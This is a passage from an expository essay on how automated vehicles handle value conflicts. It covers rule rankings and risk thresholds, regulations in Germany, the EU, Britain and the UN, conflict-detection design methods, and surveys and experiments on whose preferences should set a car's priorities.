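The main objection to strict rankings is that a trivial gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it, as with the seven-fold loss of comfort. Suppose a better estimate puts the collision figures in the cyclist example at 2.00 for the pass half a metre over the line and 2.01 for the pass a metre over. The ranking now favours the closer pass, and the cyclist loses half a metre of room to prevent one collision in a hundred million passes. Real measurements almost never tie exactly, so the top rule would decide nearly everything. Taken literally, the principle that saving time never justifies extra risk would keep the car parked, since every trip puts someone at some risk.

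The obvious fix, treating two trajectories as tied when they are close, can make the ranking circular. Suppose three trajectories have collision figures of 2.00, 2.08 and 2.16 and clearance violations of 2, 1 and 0, and differences below 0.1 count as ties. The second beats the first on clearance, the third beats the second on clearance, and the first beats the third on collisions, so the car has no best choice.

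Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, uses a fixed threshold for each rule instead:

excess risk = risk − threshold, or 0 if the risk is below the threshold

The planner ranks trajectories by how far their risk exceeds a threshold, and Wongpiromsarn proves that this ranking is never circular. With a threshold of 2.5 collisions per million, both passes that cross the line are acceptable, so the planner chooses between them by clearance and gives the cyclist an extra half metre.

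This is a good fix, but it gives up part of the original principle, because below the threshold the car accepts a higher chance of a collision in exchange for clearance, comfort or time. The ranking has become a limit on risk, much like the maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner, and somebody has to set that limit. Still, one acceptable level of risk is probably easier to debate in public than a separate trade-off for every pair of concerns.

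Wongpiromsarn's example shows how much depends on these settings. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car slows, some of them may take it as an invitation to cross.

| Car's response | Chance that someone steps out | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s |
| Brake hard | 2% | no impact |
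| Move a metre out of the lane | 0.1% | no impact |

The order of the rules is fixed: avoid pedestrians, then keep to the lane, then help traffic flow and keep the passenger comfortable. But any of the four responses is still possible, depending on what the developer tolerates, so two companies could publish the same ranking and have cars that drive quite differently past the same pavement. If the developer accepts a one in a thousand chance of collision, the car keeps going. With a stricter limit, it brakes hard, or moves out if the lane rule allows it to deviate by a metre. If the developer considers only the worst possible impact, and tolerates one at 13.2 metres per second but not at 15, the car slows down gently.

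### Who completes the order

A rulebook doesn't have to rank every rule against every other. Censi and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle and can either stay in its lane and pass close, or cross the line and leave more room. Their basic rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle first and a short route last, but leaves clearance and lane-keeping incomparable, so the two ways of passing are incomparable too.

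In the cyclist example, the same partial order would rule out squeezing past, because it has the highest chance of a collision, and leave the other two passes undecided. This has some appeal because it settles the part on which most people agree and leaves the dispute between the cyclist and the regulator visible. But the car still has to choose between the two passes. Wongpiromsarn (2026) notes in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that a planner can always complete a partial order without contradicting it, and that the best trajectory under the completed order is also optimal under the original. This holds whether clearance or lane-keeping ranks higher, so this result is no reason to prefer either.

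Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulation set the priorities after public debate, with developers resolving any remaining ambiguity. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests completing the priority order through empirical studies or local driving data. Using local data would make the car predictable to local drivers, but the car would also adopt their habits. In the Waymo scenarios, the recorded human drivers broke the rulebook's rule on sideways clearance in 45 percent of time steps. The recordings don't show whether people drive too close to things or the written rule is stricter than it needs to be.

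### Public standards as rankings

Governments have already written some priorities down. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, a 2017 report by a commission that Germany's transport minister appointed, contains 20 rules. According to a summary by iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre, the rules always put protecting human life first in dangerous situations and say a car should damage property rather than injure a person. They also forbid distinguishing people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition in unavoidable accidents. Forbidding a consideration is stronger than ranking it last, because a consideration ranked last still breaks ties.

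The commission does not allow a car to offset one victim against another, although it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It leaves open what a car should do when it must choose between lives, because it thinks nobody can standardise such decisions in advance. It says little about how much room a car should give a cyclist.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving began as a federal government bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular service. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act makes part of the commission's ranking a technical requirement. The accident-avoidance system must take account of the importance of what it might damage, give human life the highest priority, and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

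The same section covers more ordinary conflicts. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must come to a safe stop and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. A broken-down lorry blocking the lane where a solid line forbids crossing would trigger this procedure. A slow cyclist probably would not, because the car can lawfully follow her until the line ends. In that case, the law ranks the traffic rule strictly above both the passenger's time and the cyclist's wish not to be followed.

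In its advisory 2020 report, the European Commission's expert group asked that automated vehicles not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving, and that no category of road user end up at greater risk. This rules out making passengers safer by putting cyclists at greater risk, even if total harm falls. The group was more flexible about traffic rules, recommending that policymakers consider whether to change a rule, let automated vehicles break it in some circumstances, or hand the decision to a person. It left the exact distribution of risk to shared ethical principles and further public discussion.

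Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets thresholds without ranking them. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel in a way that is "acceptably safe" and carries an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, which ministers must write so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

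The phrase "careful and competent" sets a level of safety but doesn't determine which manoeuvre a vehicle should make. Careful and competent drivers disagree about overtaking on a solid line, as the specialists in the Delft interviews did. A fleet could also be as safe as such drivers overall while shifting some risk from its passengers to cyclists. The European group's condition would rule this out if it were binding.

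### The regulator as a party or as the source of limits

The Delft trajectory score includes the policymaker as one weighted party alongside the passenger and the cyclist, so a passenger's hurry can outweigh the law if it is great enough. Under the German Act, the law is a limit on everyone, and the car must stay behind the cyclist even when the other lane is empty and the passenger wants to pass.

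Each view fits part of what a regulator does. A ban on crossing a line is one rule among many, and it can reasonably give way to a more important one. But a regulator also decides which rules are more important, and it does so on behalf of passengers and cyclists alike, so weighing its decision against their interests would count those interests twice. In Censi and colleagues' scheme, public authorities would ideally set the priorities. The ban on crossing the line would then rank below avoiding collisions, so a car that crossed to avoid a crash would still be following the regulator's priorities.

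Ranking is difficult when the regulator has written a rule but hasn't said where it ranks among other priorities. A company that treats the rule against crossing a solid line as absolute may inconvenience everyone for no benefit, while a company that gives the rule a weight has decided for itself when the law applies. Regulators can reduce this problem by writing exceptions, such as the British one that lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist.

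## Finding value conflicts during design

A ban on crossing the line will sometimes trap a car behind a slow cyclist, and someone has to notice this before anyone can write an exception. Developers could look for situations in which values conflict across the rest of a car's driving, decide what the car should do in each, and record the decision. The AIhub account of the method by Rakow and colleagues calls such conflict scenarios "core design artefacts".

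On this view, a total score adds little. An engineer can act on a finding that the car splashes cyclists on wet roads, but not on a score of 0.36 alone. A score can also mislead because it covers only the concerns somebody thought to include. Rakow and colleagues do not argue against scores in general, but their method is a good test of how far developers can get without one.

### When a car is in conflict

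Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning*, developed the formal model behind the method. They take from the peace researcher Johan Galtung the idea that a conflict involves incompatible goals, opposing actions and inconsistent beliefs. If two agents, A and B, know everything relevant, they are in conflict when all of the following hold:

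- A would achieve all its goals if B did what A asked.
- B would achieve all its goals if A did what B asked.
- Nothing they could do would achieve all the goals of both.

Suppose car A is heading for an obstacle on a two-lane motorway while car B approaches from behind in the other lane. A's goal is to change lanes at once, and B's is to keep its speed. Either car can achieve its goal if the other cooperates, but they can't both do so.

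Real cars have incomplete information, so the model gives each agent a set of possible worlds that fit its evidence. In one example, car A's radar indicates that car B is fast, while its lidar (a laser scanner) indicates that B is slow. A prefers to pull out behind B if B is fast and ahead of B if B is slow. No single plan works in both worlds, so A believes it may be in conflict. If B reports that it is fast and A trusts the report, A can rule out the other world. It can then pull out behind B, which suits them both, so the conflict existed only in A's beliefs.

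In Damm and colleagues' model, cars first share their observations, then their plans, then their goals. They negotiate which goals to give up only if they still have no joint solution. For this negotiation, the model assumes a function that assigns a value to every combination of goals, so resolving a conflict still depends on numbers that someone has to choose.

Rakow and colleagues describe conflict more loosely, as a situation in which no strategy clearly serves an agent's goals best, given what the agent believes. A car that cannot detect when it is frightening a cyclist therefore has an obvious best strategy, which is to pass close and save time, even though the conflict is real. Missing a conflict is probably worse than wrongly detecting one, because the car drives on when it might otherwise have hesitated or asked for help.

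Rakow and colleagues represent the car's moral and social obligations to other people as the goals of an imaginary agent, E. A value conflict is then a conflict between the car's goals and E's, so developers can search for it with the same tools they use for other goal conflicts. Unlike a real road user, E cannot get in the car's way, so the car can always ignore it.

Rakow and colleagues say they do not know how often a car may ignore E before it counts as misaligned. They suggest quotas, such as putting the environment ahead of driving efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A quota may work for fuel, where savings on one trip make up for waste on another, but it works badly for fear, because giving six cyclists in ten enough room does not make up for frightening the other four.

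### From a close pass to a change in the design

Rakow and colleagues illustrate the method's five steps with the example of cyclists who feel intimidated by a car that passes them closely but legally.

1. **Cautious assumptions.** Developers make a deliberately conservative first guess at what each party values. In the example, they model the car as only weakly committed to the cyclist's comfort, so that conflicts come to the surface.
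2. **A model of the interaction.** They write down the goals, beliefs and possible actions of the car and the cyclist, including the distance that the car believes is safe.
3. **A search for conflicts.** They run simulations or a reachability analysis, which works systematically through the states that the model can get into. This turns up passes that are legal but still cause discomfort.
4. **Discussion with the parties.** They show these passes to cyclists, for example as animations, and vary details such as the lighting and the road surface.
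5. **Revision.** They correct the model and the assumptions, then repeat the search and the discussion until the results match what people expect well enough.

In the example, cyclists mind splashing water, noise and obstruction as well as distance. Although the example is hypothetical, it is a good argument for the list. The cyclist's score in the Delft method depends on how close the car is and for how long, so no choice of weights or thresholds would have revealed the concern about splashing.

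Once developers know about a conflict, they can change the car's beliefs, capabilities or goals. For example, they could add sensors that detect a cyclist's discomfort, disable close overtaking, or relax the goal of a short journey. Rakow and colleagues write that any one of these changes can remove the conflict. That seems too optimistic for a narrow road, where a car that can no longer pass closely has to stay behind the cyclist. The developers have then settled the conflict against the passenger, and a good list of conflicts would record that.

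Software can already find some conflicts between rules if people write the rules precisely enough. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care robot that must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call within four minutes of finding its user on the floor, unless she refuses, in which case it must not call during those four minutes. If the robot finds her on the floor, she refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call within two minutes but must not call for another three.

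An automated check finds this clash. Calinescu and colleagues suggest removing it by shortening the ban on calling to one minute, although letting a fire override her refusal seems more natural. The software cannot choose between these repairs. Calinescu and colleagues also accept that sometimes no set of rules and capabilities will work, and that developers should then stop. For a car, that might mean staying out of certain streets.

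### Where each order of priorities applies

An operational design domain specifies the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. Rakow and colleagues propose adding values to it. Their *value-aligned operational design domain* states which goals the car may sacrifice for which others in a given setting, and when it must hand the decision to someone else. The goals can be partially ordered, as in a rulebook. There are also conditions for entering, staying in and leaving the domain, and the car must determine with enough confidence that each is met.

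Their example is a motorway trip on which the car may decide how to trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic. It can enter the domain only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted up to 20% more travel time. If the car is 85% confident that the increase will exceed that limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

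A robotaxi might have the following entry for a school street. It is an illustration, and all its details are invented.

| Part of the entry | School street |
|---|---|
| Entering | The car is at least 50% confident that it is approaching a school while children are arriving or leaving |
| Order of goals | 1. Avoid hitting anyone. 2. Obey traffic law and leave children plenty of room. 3. Get the passenger there on time and keep traffic moving, with neither ranked above the other |
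| Staying | The sensors cover both pavements, and the link to a remote operator works |
| Leaving | The car is at least 95% confident that it has left the street or that the children have gone |
| Handing over | If the car has been stuck for a minute, or can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it stays where it is and asks the operator |
| Recorded decisions | The car drives at 15 km/h and does not overtake bicycles. If a passenger asks to get out at the school gate, it continues to the next marked bay |

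The confidence levels differ because treating an ordinary street as a school street wastes a little time, while the reverse mistake could injure a child. The speed still involves a trade-off, since driving at 15 km/h instead of 30 on a 300-metre street adds 36 seconds to the passenger's trip, and somebody has to decide that the children's safety and comfort justify the delay. Setting a weight in a cost function involves the same kind of choice, but here a parent or a passenger can read the choice and object to it, and changing it does not affect how the car drives on a motorway.

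Handing over the decision works in this entry because a stopped car can usually wait. Rakow and colleagues want the car to estimate the last moment at which an answer would still help, explain the conflict to whoever has to decide, and prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case none comes. Some situations leave no time for this. *Brake or Drive* (Rakow and Schwammberger, 2023) mentions a road that suddenly floods and a lorry whose load is about to fall in front of the car. Developers have to make those decisions in advance or leave them to the motion planner.

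### Value Sensitive Design and a family car

Methods for finding value conflicts during design are older than automated driving. Value Sensitive Design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman pioneered in the 1990s, combines three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers identify everyone a technology affects, directly or indirectly, and what those people value. In the empirical investigation, they check these ideas with those people through interviews, surveys and other methods. In the technical investigation, they examine how particular features support or undermine the values.

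*Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles* (Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer, 2020) applies the approach to autoELF, a planned driverless car for families. The car would carry children and elderly people on their own, so it would need to do things a parent does now when driving, such as checking that everyone gets out safely. The team had considered only what passengers needed. Value Sensitive Design led them to list ten stakeholder groups, including developers, maintenance staff and control-room operators, and to note which values each function would serve or impair. The table shows four of the paper's seven examples.

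| Function | Values served | Values impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping only at suitable places | Safety, accessibility, simplicity, traceability | Mobility, freedom, efficiency |
| Limiting what some passengers, such as children, can do | Safety, trust | Mobility, freedom, privacy |
| Letting every family member order the car and plan trips | Mobility, freedom, trust, accessibility, ownership, transparency | Safety, efficiency |
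| Filming the inside of the car | Safety, efficiency, traceability, transparency | Freedom, trust, privacy, ownership |

All seven functions impaired at least one value, and five restricted someone's freedom. Some conflicts are between people. When the car stops a child from changing the destination, the child loses freedom for the sake of safety and trust, which are mostly the parents' concerns. Other conflicts are within one person. A passenger may trust a car that won't stop in a dangerous place but also feel trapped while it looks for a better one. Health monitoring sets a passenger's welfare against privacy, and Graubohm and colleagues suggest leaving the system off until a new user agrees to it.

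These findings are the design team's own ideas, drawn only from an initial conceptual investigation done without psychologists. The team still planned to interview the people concerned. It listed other road users as a group but left them out of its overview of what each group values, because it considered them mainly relevant to the driving function. However, where a car stops and when its doors open also matter a great deal to passing cyclists.

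Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, found only 17 projects in two decades of publications that had completed all three investigations. Seven of these recognised that values might conflict, and only one offered a structured, repeatable method for dealing with such conflicts. Rakow and colleagues present their model as a complement to Value Sensitive Design. The model gives developers a systematic way to find situations to ask people about, but it does not determine whom they should favour.

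### What a list can miss

The method is still a proposal. The 2025 paper reports no field trial and no use of the five steps with actual cyclists. The shorter version by Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2026) presents the method as a vision in its title, *On the Vision of Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents Through Conflict Sensitivity*.

The discussions may be hard to arrange. Flipse and Puylaert (2017), in *Organizing a Collaborative Development of Technological Design Requirements*, held workshops to turn values into requirements for automated cars. They could not find representatives of manufacturers, users, other road users and government who were able and willing to come, so engineering students played the parts. The workshops still produced some useful ideas. One group turned better traffic flow into a requirement that people without automated cars have travel times at least as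 good as today's. The student playing another road user wanted "safety" to include feeling safe. But a student playing a cyclist cannot report how it feels to be passed closely by a car for someone who rides to work every day.

A search is also limited to conflicts between things in the model. In the splashing example, the computer finds the close pass, but cyclists have to point out the water. Adding detail soon makes the search unmanageable, since ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the road is wet, give 1,024 versions of a single pass. Rakow and Schwammberger plan to start with simple models and add complexity gradually, and they expect some early conflicts to be spurious.

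Handing control to a person when conditions change gives some protection against situations developers did not foresee, but only if the car detects the change. If the car does not detect that it is frightening a cyclist, for example, it will not hand over control.

A list also doesn't show which conflicts are worst, so a company with 400 entries and time to deal with only 40 before launch needs a way to choose. Counting entries does not help, because splitting one into wet-road and dry-road versions raises the count without making anyone worse off. Sorting them roughly by how often they occur and how badly they could end would probably be enough. This brings back some scoring, but it only determines what engineers work on first, whereas the weights in a motion planner determine how the car drives.

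Regulators might also want a total to compare companies, but they are regulating safety without one. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft United Nations rules on automated driving call for a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, instead of a single performance threshold. A company could document its value conflicts in much the same way.

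Rakow and colleagues recommend monitoring cars after release to find conflicts that nobody foresaw. The car would log its surroundings and its own behaviour, people would report driving that bothered them, and developers would compare the logs with the reports. If the car had logged only speed and distance, developers might not be able to explain a complaint about splashing. They could then add road conditions to the log and watch for the next case.

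Part of this will soon be routine, because the global rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform in service, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's summary of the draft, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, says that they must report "critical and significant occurrences". If a vehicle overtakes a cyclist legally and frightens her without touching her, that may well not count as such an occurrence. She would then have to complain to the company herself, which is harder for her than for the passenger, who has the company's app.

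## Whose preferences supply the numbers

Relying on complaints favours the passenger. Every method of representing value conflict involves a similar choice of whose preferences to use, because each needs goals, weights or an order of priorities. Many of the published numbers are guesses or come from convenient sources, such as the penalties in a simulator benchmark. Researchers have looked for better numbers in public surveys, interviews with specialists, discussions with the people affected, and people's actual choices. These sources give conflicting results, even on whether a vehicle should cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist.

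### What people approve of and what they would buy

The best-known surveys are about crashes. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which repeats one of the studies with language models, gives a typical question. The respondent and a family member are crossing a bridge by car when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can swerve into the river and kill both passengers, or stay on course and kill the pedestrians.

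People in the original study agreed that a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives was more moral, but they did not want to own one. Their median likelihood of buying, out of 100, was 50 for a car that would protect them and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative. This is a social dilemma because everyone gains if other people's cars save the most lives, but each buyer is tempted to choose a car that protects the buyer. The review *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports that Joo and Kim found a similar mismatch in 2023.

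The same person can supply one set of numbers as a car buyer and another as a citizen. A manufacturer that surveys its customers will collect their answers as buyers, while a government consultation will collect their answers as citizens. A planner tuned to the buyers' answers would give less weight to everyone outside the car.

The Moral Machine experiment of 2018 asked people around the world to judge crash dilemmas. According to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, 492,921 volunteers took part. In one dilemma, a car whose brakes have failed can either hit a woman and two children at a crossing or swerve into a barrier, killing a woman and two elderly people inside. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists the nine preferences the experiment measured, each as a difference in probability. A value of 0.5 for age would mean that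 people spared the young 50 percentage points more often than the old. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, the strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

These numbers are of little use for everyday driving. Only two of the nine comparisons, pedestrians against passengers and lawful against unlawful road users, resemble the dispute in the cyclist example, and a preference about who should die cannot be used to decide how long a passenger should wait. The participants were also self-selected, so they do not represent any country's population. Even a popular preference may be one that a car should not act on. Germany's ethics commission, for example, rules out favoring the young.

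Later studies have answered some of the doubts about crash surveys, including whether people would act as they said. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had participants drive through crash dilemmas in virtual reality, and most still spared the larger number. *How does the method change what we measure?* concludes that text and virtual reality give broadly comparable results for these dilemmas. How certain the harm is seems to matter more than the format. In the experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, people were more likely to prefer saving pedestrians when the pedestrians' risk of injury was higher. Other surveys found that people want a car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not that gives the best outcome.

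### The same person in a different seat

People's answers also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked participants to judge crash dilemmas as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and the role strongly affected which action they preferred. Participants tended to protect themselves even when the other option would clearly save more lives, although less so as the number of lives grew. A further experiment showed no sign that a wish to look good had distorted the answers.

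People's roles also affect their preferences at low speed, though not always in their own favor. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) asked 116 people about a driverless golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. They randomly assigned each person to be a pedestrian or a passenger, so the role itself probably explains any large difference between the groups. In one scene, the cart is stuck behind a pedestrian, with other people on one side and traffic cones on the other. Most pedestrians said they would move aside, while most passengers wanted the cart to stay behind.

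The passengers thought that waiting was safest and that the cart should not rely on people getting out of its way. But several pedestrians said that having the cart behind them would make them anxious. A company that surveyed only passengers might build a cart that politely follows people who want it to pass. (The questions differed slightly. Pedestrians chose what they would do, and passengers chose what they would expect to happen.)

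Krügel and Uhl's survey of ordinary driving seems to contradict these results. They asked 1,807 Germans to position a self-driving car between two other road users with a slider. People moved the car away from the fuller vehicle by about two of the slider's 99 steps for each extra person in it, although the middle position gave the fewest collisions. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car. In a follow-up, about nine in ten knew that the middle was safest for them, so they had probably accepted the extra risk knowingly.

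This is good evidence that people are less selfish about small risks than about certain death. But the survey compared passengers with neutral observers, and nobody answered as the cyclist or as a passenger in one of the other cars. The respondents also had nothing to lose, so Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with money that participants forfeit if their car crashes. Every collision in the scenario killed everyone involved, so the small extra distance that people gave cyclists is weak evidence of how they would allow for a cyclist's greater vulnerability.

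### What specialists can and cannot supply

Specialists know more than most people about what sensors miss and how other drivers react. Suryana and colleagues recruited the 18 specialists for the Delft interviews through their professional networks and then through referrals. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, and all but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The specialists gave 13 kinds of reason, which include safety, the law, emissions, local customs and proper warning before a driver has to take over. The list is useful for checking what a planner leaves out, but less useful as a set of weights, because five of the 13 kinds each came from a single specialist.

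Suryana and colleagues derive a rough order of priorities from the interviews. The law comes after safety, and the car obeys it by default but may break it for comfort, efficiency or the environment if the car stays fully safe.

The support for this flexibility about rules is weaker than it looks. The interviewers asked what the road users *would* do next, and specialists volunteered their views on what the car *should* do. The interviews therefore do not show that all 17 others disagreed with the lone legal specialist who wanted the car to stay behind. The paper also describes one participant both as defending strict rule-following and as wanting the car to overtake.

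The panel had no one from a regulator, an insurer or a planning office, and Suryana and colleagues recommend including all three in future. Nobody took part as a cyclist either. Later in the interview, each specialist imagined being the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker in turn, and scored from 0 to 100 how well the car's driving accounted for that person's wishes at seven moments of an overtake. The researchers left these answers for future work. They could help correct the cyclist's curve in the trajectory score, but they are specialists' guesses about how a cyclist feels.

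Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *‘That’s just weird’*, interviewed 46 experts about automated cars that face life-and-death decisions. Thirty-three had worked directly on such cars, ten worked in related fields and three were involved in regulation. The panel did not include pedestrians or cyclists as such. Sixteen of the experts argued that a car does not really make these decisions, because they come from its designers, its data or other outside influences. One asked whether the car would copy moral, immoral or average people. Some experts worried that every car would make the same choice where human drivers would differ, while others preferred a machine's consistency. The experts did not agree on whose values the cars should use. In two experiments, lay participants preferred to leave such decisions to human drivers (Dong, You and Li, 2025, *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived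 Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*).

The numbers could instead come from professional ethicists. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked 457 of them to judge human drivers in stories about ordinary traffic. In one, a parent late for school reaches a yellow light and either stops or speeds up. Some ethicists read the stories and others watched them as video clips. The table shows their average ratings from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

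| Format | Driver obeys the rule | Driver breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.79 | 5.17 |
| Video | 4.94 | 3.28 |

A developer who used these ratings to set a weight for traffic law would reward breaking the law if they relied on the text survey and penalise it if they relied on the video survey. Cecchini and colleagues found that ethicists who favoured different moral theories judged the scenes similarly, and they argue that cars could be designed around such shared judgements. This agreement is encouraging, but it is of little use for setting weights if the weight changes with the survey format. The driver's character had the largest effect on the ratings, and it is unclear what would count as character in a robotaxi.

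### Asking the people affected

Asking road users directly can bring up concerns that nobody thought to include. *Safety and justice conflicts in the age of connected and automated vehicles* (Martínez-Buelvas, Rakotonirainy and colleagues, 2025) uses thematic analysis, which looks for recurring themes in what people say, to study the views of pedestrians and car drivers. Themes help developers decide what to model, but not how much weight to give each concern. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) uses a survey of more than 1,200 people to study how pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh see automated vehicles, and reports differences between demographic groups. Questions about trust and safety can show whether people accept the cars, but not how much of a passenger's time they would trade for more room.

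Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) tried to get closer to usable numbers in *Self-driving but guided by people*. They want communities to help write an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of how people expect a vehicle to behave. They analysed 1,502 responses to a British survey about a self-driving bus, mostly from people recruited through Facebook, and held two London workshops with 15 people in total.

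In one survey item, similar to the Delft cyclist case, respondents rated their agreement that the bus should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic, for example by crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist riding at 14 miles per hour. Average agreement was 7.68 out of 10, and 41% agreed completely. By contrast, most of the Delft specialists who gave an opinion wanted the car to cross.

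The questions may explain some of this gap. Fourteen miles per hour is too fast for the British exception for slow cyclists, and the statement mentions traffic but not the cyclist's unease at being followed. Even so, a rulebook based on the survey would probably rank not crossing the line above avoiding delay, and one based on the interviews would probably reverse that order.

The same respondents mostly agreed that the bus should cross double white lines to avoid hitting a pedestrian (average 7.32). To rank priorities overall, Reed and colleagues assigned most of the statements to one or more of eight factors, counted agreement for or against each factor, and averaged the results. Legality ranked surprisingly low, apparently because some of its statements, like this one, were about breaking a rule to prevent harm. With a different mix of statements, it would have ranked higher even if respondents'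 opinions had stayed the same.

The average score also hid disagreement about whether the bus should put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision, even at other road users' expense. The average was 5.23, which looks like indifference. A quarter of respondents did choose the midpoint, but about 14% chose one of the two lowest scores and about 14% chose one of the two highest.

Workshop participants had time to notice complications. They disliked the idea of a bus taking risks to save time, but one recalled a bus that got through a blocked junction only because its driver edged out. They also said that the bus should always obey the law, until one thought of a traffic light stuck on red. A survey with fixed statements can't easily capture this kind of second thought. But 15 people are far too few to set weights for a country, and nine others accepted an invitation but did not turn up.

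### Learning values from choices

People can often choose between two options without being able to put a number on either. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on such choices, inferring from people's behaviour the goals that would explain it. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that behaviour may show only which options people like best, not how they would rank the rest. In their software, each agent therefore compares pairs of trajectories, both overall and on each value separately.

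In one test, a car crosses a grid of roads and has to balance reaching its destination, respecting pedestrians and avoiding bumps. The software learns a shared measure of each value and then sorts the agents into groups with similar priorities. Each group gets its own weights, which add up to 1:

score for a group = w₁ × achievement + w₂ × safety + w₃ × comfort

Finally, the software learns a way of driving that suits each group. The test society had 28 simulated agents with 14 different sets of weights. The software usually sorted them into four to six groups and correctly predicted about 91% of the agents' overall preferences in held-back comparisons.

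Keeping the groups separate avoids an average that suits nobody, but the car still has to choose one trajectory when a passenger from one group meets a cyclist from another. The researchers gave the simulated agents the same kind of weighted sum that the software is designed to find, so the test does not show that real people have such weights. The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, but a driver and a cyclist may well disagree about what counts as a safe pass.

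Real driving reflects habit and power as well as values. A driver who passes close to a cyclist may never have thought about the gap. A pedestrian who waits for a line of cars may value her time as much as the drivers value theirs, but she would be the one to get hurt if they failed to stop. Software that observed pedestrians stepping aside for the golf cart would probably infer that they don't mind giving way. But six of the reasons they gave mentioned the risk of being hit, so a car that learned from such encounters would take advantage of people's fear.

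Krügel and Uhl make a related argument for surveys. Drivers in a real situation follow their immediate interests, even when these conflict with principles they would endorse beforehand. An automated car could follow those principles instead.

### Comparing and combining the answers

Even if a developer has asked the right people, the result of adding up their scores can depend on how each person uses the scale. Suppose the passenger gives a close pass 0.9 and a wide pass 0.7, and the cyclist gives them 0.4 and 0.5. The close pass wins by 1.3 to 1.2. But the cyclist may avoid extreme answers and score everything between 0.4 and 0.6, while the passenger uses the whole scale. If the developer stretches the cyclist's scores to run from 0 to 1, her score for the close pass becomes 0 and her score for the wide pass stays at 0.5. The wide pass now wins by 1.2 to 0.9, although her opinion hasn't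 changed.

Stretching the scores is not neutral either, because it treats each party's worst outcome as equally bad, as the Delft scores do. The two sets of answers don't show whether one person's 0.8 means the same as another's. A common unit such as seconds of delay helps a little, but ten seconds matter more to someone on the way to a hospital. Another option is to have the same people experience both roles and compare them on a single scale.

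Voting avoids the problem by using only rankings, but it has other problems. In this invented example, the passenger is nervous about driving in the opposite lane.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Squeeze past | Cross the line | Stay behind |
| Cyclist | Cross the line | Stay behind | Squeeze past |
| Regulator | Stay behind | Squeeze past | Cross the line |

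Two of the three prefer squeezing past to crossing the line, two prefer crossing to staying behind, and two prefer staying behind to squeezing past. Whatever the car does, a majority would prefer another option. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings of three or more options violates at least one of a few reasonable conditions.

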